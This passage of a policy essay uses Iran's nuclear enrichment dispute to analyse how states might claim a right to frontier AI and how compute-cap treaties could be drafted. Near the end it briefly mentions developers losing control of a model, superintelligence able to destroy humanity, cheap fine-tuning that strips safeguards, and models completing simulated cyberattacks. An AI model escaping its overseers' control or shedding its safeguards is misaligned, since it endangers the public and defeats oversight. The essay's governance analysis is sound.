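American allies have objected too. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration published a rule that let 18 close partners buy AI chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries, and barred sales to China, Russia and Iran. The rule put some members of the European Union in the favoured group and others, including Poland, in the capped one. The European Commission responded that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Like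 George W. Bush's 2004 policy on enrichment equipment, Biden's rule sorted countries into classes and annoyed several that had done nothing wrong. But the Europeans asked a friendly supplier to reconsider and did not claim a right to the chips.

China's actions in 2025 resemble Iran's position more than China's statements do. That summer the US government allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip with reduced performance. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Iran has similarly preferred its own centrifuges to Russian fuel. But China may simply have feared hidden controls in the chips or wanted to protect its own manufacturers. Demand for the best foreign chips still remained strong. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October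 2024 and May 2025.

### The most capable systems

China's phrase "develop and use AI" is broad enough to include frontier models, but the 2023 initiative does not mention them separately. It also makes no demand comparable to Iran's insistence on enriching uranium on its own soil.

Iran is even more restrained about AI. When the UN asked its members in 2025 for their views on military uses of AI, Iran did not assert a right to the technology. It answered that the authority to regulate AI must remain "the sovereign prerogative of Member States", and that any international rules should be legally binding and agreed by consensus at the UN. It also rejected "discriminatory" approaches and double standards, as it does in nuclear diplomacy.

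The United States, which has the most computing power, has also been the bluntest in refusing outside control. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He did not need to invoke a right, because no other government could stop American companies. Iran began to talk publicly about its right to enrich uranium when other countries were trying to make it stop. Perhaps no state has made a similar claim about frontier AI only because no one has yet tried to take it away from a country that has it.

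### Khamenei's warning about an AI agency

Ali Khamenei has linked AI to nuclear technology. On 27 August 2024, at his first meeting with Pezeshkian's cabinet, he told ministers that merely using AI was no advantage and that Iran had to master its "deep layers". He added that "tomorrow they might establish an IAEA-like body", according to MEMRI's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024), which translates a video from his website. Iran, he said, would then need permission to use AI for some purposes and would be refused it for others.

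*Iran Digest* (2024), from the Indian research institute IDSA, cites the English site of Khamenei's office for the same passage. In its summary, he warned of an exclusive domain "akin to atomic energy agency", controlled by the countries that dominate the technology. *Leader green lights 'engagement', nixes trust in enemy*, in the state newspaper Iran Daily, omits the nuclear comparison but reports that he warned power-seekers would set up an AI agency to hold other countries back.

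This misdescribes the IAEA, which does not issue permits to enrich. The restrictions on Iran came from the Security Council, suppliers and the deals Iran signed. But the agency's board sent Iran's case to the Council in 2006, so it is understandable that an Iranian leader would remember the inspectors as the start of the trouble.

Khamenei's advice to acquire AI before the rules arrive was practical, and he did not say that Iran had a right to the technology. Nuclear history gives this advice some support, since Bush's 2004 policy favoured countries that already had enrichment plants. If other governments draw the same conclusion, merely discussing an AI agency could encourage them to acquire the technology sooner.

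His contrast between using AI and mastering it is also the familiar one between having a technology's benefits and having the capability to produce them. A country that relies on a foreign company's model is in roughly the same position as Iran with its Bushehr reactor, which runs on Russian fuel, because it has the service only as long as the supplier provides it.

### How close is the resemblance?

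| | Enrichment in Iran | AI in China | AI in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text to cite | Article IV of the NPT | None on AI; trade rules for chips | None |
| Achievement to defend | Centrifuges made at home | Models close to the American frontier | Little so far |
| Public that cares | Yes, on most polling | Pride in Chinese technology | No sign of a popular cause |
| History of denial | Cancelled contracts, sanctions, attacks | Export limits, and Soviet refusals before them | Sanctions |

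The clearest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is that Iran can cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran News Daily's *Iran Declares Peaceful Nuclear Energy an “Inalienable and Non-Negotiable Right”* reports Iran's claim, in which at least the word "inalienable" comes from the NPT. States can also base further demands on the treaty. A working paper for its 2026 review conference, available from the United Nations, argues from Article IV that developed countries must "fully comply with their legal obligations" to help poorer ones with nuclear energy. States have no comparable treaty text to cite for AI. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

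States don't need a treaty to be free to build AI, because they may generally do what no rule forbids. Goodman makes much the same argument about enrichment. But politicians have no treaty sentence about AI that they can use as a slogan.

China has the stronger case on achievement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step and rivalled the leading American systems, and Gomes points out that it did so under severe export restrictions. Both China and Iran are proud of their achievements even though they relied partly on foreign technology. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips, and Iran's first centrifuges followed a Dutch design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) discusses the work of the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, who has studied prestige in the space race and sees possible parallels in the rivalry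 between the United States and China over AI.

Iran has far less AI development to defend. It set up a National Artificial Intelligence Organization in July 2024 and wants to be among the world's top ten in AI within a decade. Iran International reported that it ranked 94th of 193 countries that year on an index of how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Khamenei complained in August 2024 that the AI effort begun under Raisi "unfortunately remains unfinished", according to the security company Recorded Future. Iran (2024) put a lack of investment first in a list of obstacles for a UN commission that autumn.

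Chips arouse some popular feeling in China. In August 2023 Huawei, a company under American sanctions, released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor while the American commerce secretary was visiting, and Chinese internet users celebrated by jokingly naming her the phone's ambassador. Enjoying a rival's embarrassment shows a much weaker attachment to chips than treating them as a sacred value would. But the lack of a mass cause today is only slightly reassuring, because Iran's nuclear programme went from obscurity to a popular slogan in about a decade.

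Foreign powers have long denied China technology and, as with Iran, one of them was a partner that broke its promise. In June 1959 the Soviet Union went back on a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb. China built its own and code-named it 596, after the year and month of the refusal. Chinese leaders can therefore present the chip limits as part of an older story, in which China learned from foreign refusals to rely on itself. Most G77 countries have been held back more by poverty than by refusal, so they have a grievance about inequality but no particular broken contract to cite.

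The comparison between enrichment and AI is weakest on the technologies themselves. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the development, and the work is hard to detect. AI's wide usefulness could make a claimed right to it stronger than Iran's claim to enrichment. Iran has struggled to show that its centrifuges contribute enough electricity to justify their cost, but a government defending AI could point to its use in hospitals, schools and factories.

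The same breadth makes it harder for a state to renounce the use of AI as a weapon. Iran can promise to enrich uranium and never build a bomb, and inspectors can at least look for signs that uranium is being diverted to one. In its 2025 submission on AI, Iran proposed replacing the phrase "responsible application", which it thought too vague, with "peaceful application". But it also said that armed forces could "peacefully benefit" from AI in the right circumstances, and it did not explain how anyone would tell when their use was no longer peaceful.

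## What would such a claim mean for an agreement restricting frontier AI?

Several researchers have drafted agreements that would limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By autumn 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September, fear of catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

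### What states would give up

Most proposals restrict either chips or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. States could import the newest AI chips in large numbers only if an international agency found that they regulated frontier training properly. A state would have to accept outside supervision of its training or go without the chips.

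Belfield calls the analogy between AI training and uranium enrichment "highly suggestive", because both depend on an input that few can make. By his figures, each sensitive nuclear item under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. He concedes that critics could say his agreement divides states unfairly, as they say of the NPT. He expects the agency would probably begin without China.

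Other proposals limit the training itself. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of computation, everywhere. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

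- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must approve each training run in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

States would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Governments would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else. These limits would constrain them, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI but not a right to develop it, which governments negotiating a real treaty might well want to add.

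### An invented case

The treaty and the country in this example are invented. Suppose that 90 states sign an AI treaty with these articles:

- Article 2 bans the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction or to attack essential services.
- Article 3 bans the training of any model with more than 10²⁵ operations.
- Article 4, added to win over developing countries, says that nothing in the treaty affects the inalienable right of all parties to develop and use AI for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Article 2.

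Companies in two leading countries already run models trained above the cap, and the treaty lets them continue. Meridia, a middle-income country with good engineers and a large data centre, has no such model. Three years later it announces that it will train one with 10²⁶ operations to support its hospitals and schools in its own language. It promises to respect Article 2 and invites inspectors to watch.

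Meridia's lawyers argue that the right is inalienable and covers development, that training is how people develop AI, and that hospitals are a peaceful purpose. They conclude that Article 3 may not affect the right, since "nothing in the treaty" may. The leading countries reply that a specific ban prevails over a general statement of rights, and that Meridia can have plenty of peaceful AI below the cap.

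Meridia has a stronger textual case than Iran. The NPT contains no limit on enrichment, so Iran's opponents have to infer one or find one elsewhere. The invented treaty does contain a limit, but Article 4 appears to override it. The drafters tied the right to the ban on harmful uses but forgot the cap, repeating a gap in the NPT, whose Article IV ties the right to Articles I and II but leaves out safeguards. Adding "and Article 3" would repair the text, but Meridia might then have refused to sign, or complained that the right only let it do what the treaty already allowed.

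The leading countries next offer Meridia free use of one of their models over the internet. Meridia asks what would happen to its hospitals if the countries had a political quarrel. Inspectors can confirm how many computing operations Meridia uses, but they cannot certify the purpose, because a model that summarises medical records may also help someone plan a cyberattack. The treaty does not specify who decides whether a purpose is peaceful. The two sides have now repeated most of the argument over Article IV.

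### Redrafting the clause

Drafters who followed the agreements of 2013 and 2015 would settle the amounts and avoid ruling on the right. They could replace Articles 3 and 4 with this:

1. Each party announces that for six years it will train no model with more than 10²⁵ operations, apart from the programmes listed in the annex.
2. The annex gives the size, place and monitoring of each programme, as the parties have agreed them.
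3. These limits set no precedent and do not affect any party's position on its rights under international law.
4. After six years, the same rules will apply to every party.

The annex allows Meridia to train one medical model on its own soil using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of what it wanted. Inspectors are present and can check the training run against that figure. Meridia's government can still say that it never gave up the right and that its engineers are at work, much as Iran's government could point to the centrifuges still spinning at Natanz. The leading countries can say that they recognised no right and that any exception needed their consent.

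The new clause postpones the dispute over the right for six years. During that time, each government has to tolerate the other's account of what they signed, and opponents in both countries will quote the foreign government's account as proof that their own government lost. The clause also does nothing about a party that withdraws while the others comply, as the United States did in 2018.

The expiry date is a further weakness, because six years may pass without anyone learning how to train larger models safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which it would end entirely. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify when development could safely resume. This would tie the end of the limits to evidence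 about safety, but Meridia would want to know who sits on the organisation's board. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

### Limiting the level instead of banning the activity

Iran accepted caps on enrichment in 2013 and 2015, but it has refused every demand to give up enrichment permanently. The CISSM polling on temporary and permanent limits is consistent with this pattern. An AI agreement might therefore work better with a cap than with a ban.

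This lesson has two problems. First, some states will agree to no enrichment at all, as the United Arab Emirates did. Second, a ceiling on enrichment leaves the centrifuges and engineers in place, so a state can exceed it quickly. Iran went from exceeding the 3.67% limit to enriching to 60% in less than two years.

A cap on training compute can also be a limit for one country and a ban for another. A cap of 10²⁵ operations will seem generous to a government that wants chatbots for its tax office. But a government that wants to compete at the frontier will regard it much as Iran regarded zero enrichment, because the cap rules out what it is trying to build.

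### Applying the limits to the leaders

Iranian officials have complained about unequal treatment for decades, and China makes the same complaint in its statements on AI. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An older precedent is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

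A cap that applies to everyone is still not quite equal. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the owners of these models keep running them but would bar a newcomer from training its first. The NPT similarly recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. The draft also gives the United States and China the only initial seats on the council in charge, with a veto each. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need both votes, so either country could block one at its own sites.

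Iran's case is weak evidence for equal limits, despite the many complaints about unequal treatment. Nobody has offered Iran a deal that limited its rivals in the same way, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted one. It might have refused if its leaders mainly wanted the option to build nuclear weapons. A better argument for binding the countries that lead in AI is that they have the most capable models, so an agreement that exempted them would leave out most of the risk it was meant to reduce.

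### Offering access in place of ownership

Iran did not accept foreign fuel as a substitute for its own centrifuges, partly because suppliers had cut it off before. AI users have now been cut off in a similar way. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Falling prices do not solve this problem. Gomes argues that cheap access through a company's servers only shifts a country's dependence from hardware to the company.

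But dependence is often tolerable, as it is for the many countries that import reactor fuel. According to *Sovereign AI* (2025), independence in AI is a matter of degree, and governments have to balance it against the advantages of relying on others.

AI also allows a compromise that has no close nuclear equivalent. A developer can hand over a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the recipient can then run the model on its own computers, where the supplier cannot switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries run models domestically, keep such open-weight models in reserve, negotiate guarantees of access and pool resources with their neighbours. An agreement could promise copies of approved models. That would satisfy Meridia's hospitals, though perhaps not its engineers, who wanted to build a model themselves. Countries sharing a regional data centre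 would have to agree on whose territory it would stand, a question that troubled every proposal for an Iranian fuel consortium.

Handing over copies of a model reduces safety. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A supplier can at least monitor customers who use its servers, but it cannot see what they do with a copy.

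Companies that sell independence may also create some of the demand for it. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), AI companies offer governments "sovereignty-as-a-service", including national clouds and language models. These companies benefit if governments continue to feel exposed.

### Adding payments and threats

The evidence does not support a general rule against pressure. The backfire experiments suggest that money or threats can make a compromise more offensive to people who already refuse to trade, but that evidence is modest. It also concerns nuclear power, to which Iranians may have been much more attached than anyone is to AI. And sanctions helped bring Iran into negotiations in 2013, when relief was on offer.

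The Iranian case better supports a narrower rule, that pressure works badly when the other side doubts it will end. Iran's experience after 2018 is the main example. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with severe trade restrictions to get a deal that slows AI development in both countries. A threat seems less humiliating when both countries must accept limits than when only China must stop. China would still have to believe that the United States would lift the pressure afterwards and keep to the limits itself.

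### Settling the limits early

The shah's government and the Emirates both accepted limits on making nuclear fuel before fuel production had become a national cause. Iranian politicians found such limits much harder to accept after 2002. This suggests negotiating AI limits while most countries have no frontier model to be proud of.

The advice to set limits early is sound but hard to follow. Iran was already insisting on enrichment when it had very few centrifuges, so limits would have had to come before 2002, while the programme was secret. The United States and China are well past that stage with AI. Early limits on everyone else would preserve the leaders' advantage, which is what makes limits look unfair. Talk of limits can also push countries to develop AI sooner. Khamenei, for example, advised mastering AI before an agency is set up to restrict it. Governments may not accept strict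 limits until something has frightened them, and Hatz notes that scholars find no consensus on the dangers of AI comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

### A limit that does not stay put

An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and 3.67% means the same thing every year. Training compute measures what goes into a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the cap in the invented treaty. The last column shows how long that much computation would take on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster their draft would leave unmonitored.

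| Years after signing | Operations needed to match a model trained at the original cap | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3 months |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | 10 days |

If the trend held, a small company could do in ten days what had required a large data centre six years earlier. A state that kept to the cap could by then train a model that would have taken 729 times as much computation at the start. Finke therefore warns that a compute cap alone will not pause AI development.

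One remedy is to keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise it regularly, using tests that show when a model has reached a given standard with less computation than before. This makes technical sense but would be politically awkward. For a government that presented the original cap to its public as a concession, each reduction would be another concession. Iran would be unlikely to agree to a limit on enrichment that fell by two thirds every year.

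The other remedy, as Scher and colleagues propose, is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. That could slow the trend, but it would let politicians in many countries say that foreigners want to keep their people from learning, as Ahmadinejad did with less justification.

### When the capability is itself the danger

Someone still has to turn enriched uranium into a bomb, so a promise not to build one rules out a definite act that inspectors can look for. A frontier model may need no comparable step to become dangerous. If the pessimists are right, it could be dangerous as soon as its developers finish training it, because criminals could misuse it or the developers could lose control of it.

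Much of the argument about Iran concerns whether its leaders are sincere when they say they do not want a weapon. A sincere disclaimer from Meridia would be less reassuring, because it could want AI only for its hospitals and still train something dangerous. Scher and colleagues avoid the question of motive by treating any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under this rule, inspectors would not have to argue about intentions. But a health ministry that exceeded the cap would be legally presumed to be trying to build AI that could kill everyone, and a proud government would find that hard to sign.

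Models are also easy to copy. When Iran exported enriched uranium under the 2015 deal, inspectors could weigh what was left. A government that surrendered a model could keep a copy on a few disks, and other countries might already have downloaded it. In July 2026, a British and American assessment tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a weakly defended corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. A state can therefore acquire considerable capability without training a model or claiming a right to train one.

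Another difference is that Iran's centrifuges belong to the state, while companies own most frontier models. A government that accepted limits would have to impose them on firms with the money and lawyers to resist, though some of those firms may want limits. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States might begin by slowing its own companies, which would also slow Chinese ones because the models they could learn from or steal would be less advanced. If Washington did this first, other governments would find it harder to argue that the rules were meant only for them.

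### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

Because of these differences, some scholars conclude that nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can show what will fail and give people words to explain why. That seems right about drafting, since a clause that affirms a right without settling how it relates to a prohibition will cause trouble whatever the technology. The comparison is less reliable for predicting how governments will behave. Iran is one country, with a particular history of coups, broken contracts and war, and a state without that history might agree to give up frontier training without much protest.

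### Should a claimed right stop a necessary ban?

Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a worldwide halt. Their draft agreement would let states use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who tried to build it, including countries that had never signed. They list the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 among the precedents, but note that precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures work.

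If supporters of a ban are right about the danger, a claimed right is a weak objection, because sovereignty does not ordinarily include a right to risk everyone else's lives. Governments that doubt the danger will ask who made the estimate and who gets to act on it. The Iranian case shows some of what can happen when a ban is imposed on a state that rejects it, though it cannot settle how dangerous AI is. Neither pressure nor bombing persuaded Iran to renounce enrichment, and after the bombing, inspectors lost track of its uranium. Losing track would be worse under an AI ban, whose supporters believe that a single hidden project that succeeds could be fatal. They therefore have more reason than most to want terms that a reluctant government could accept and defend at home.
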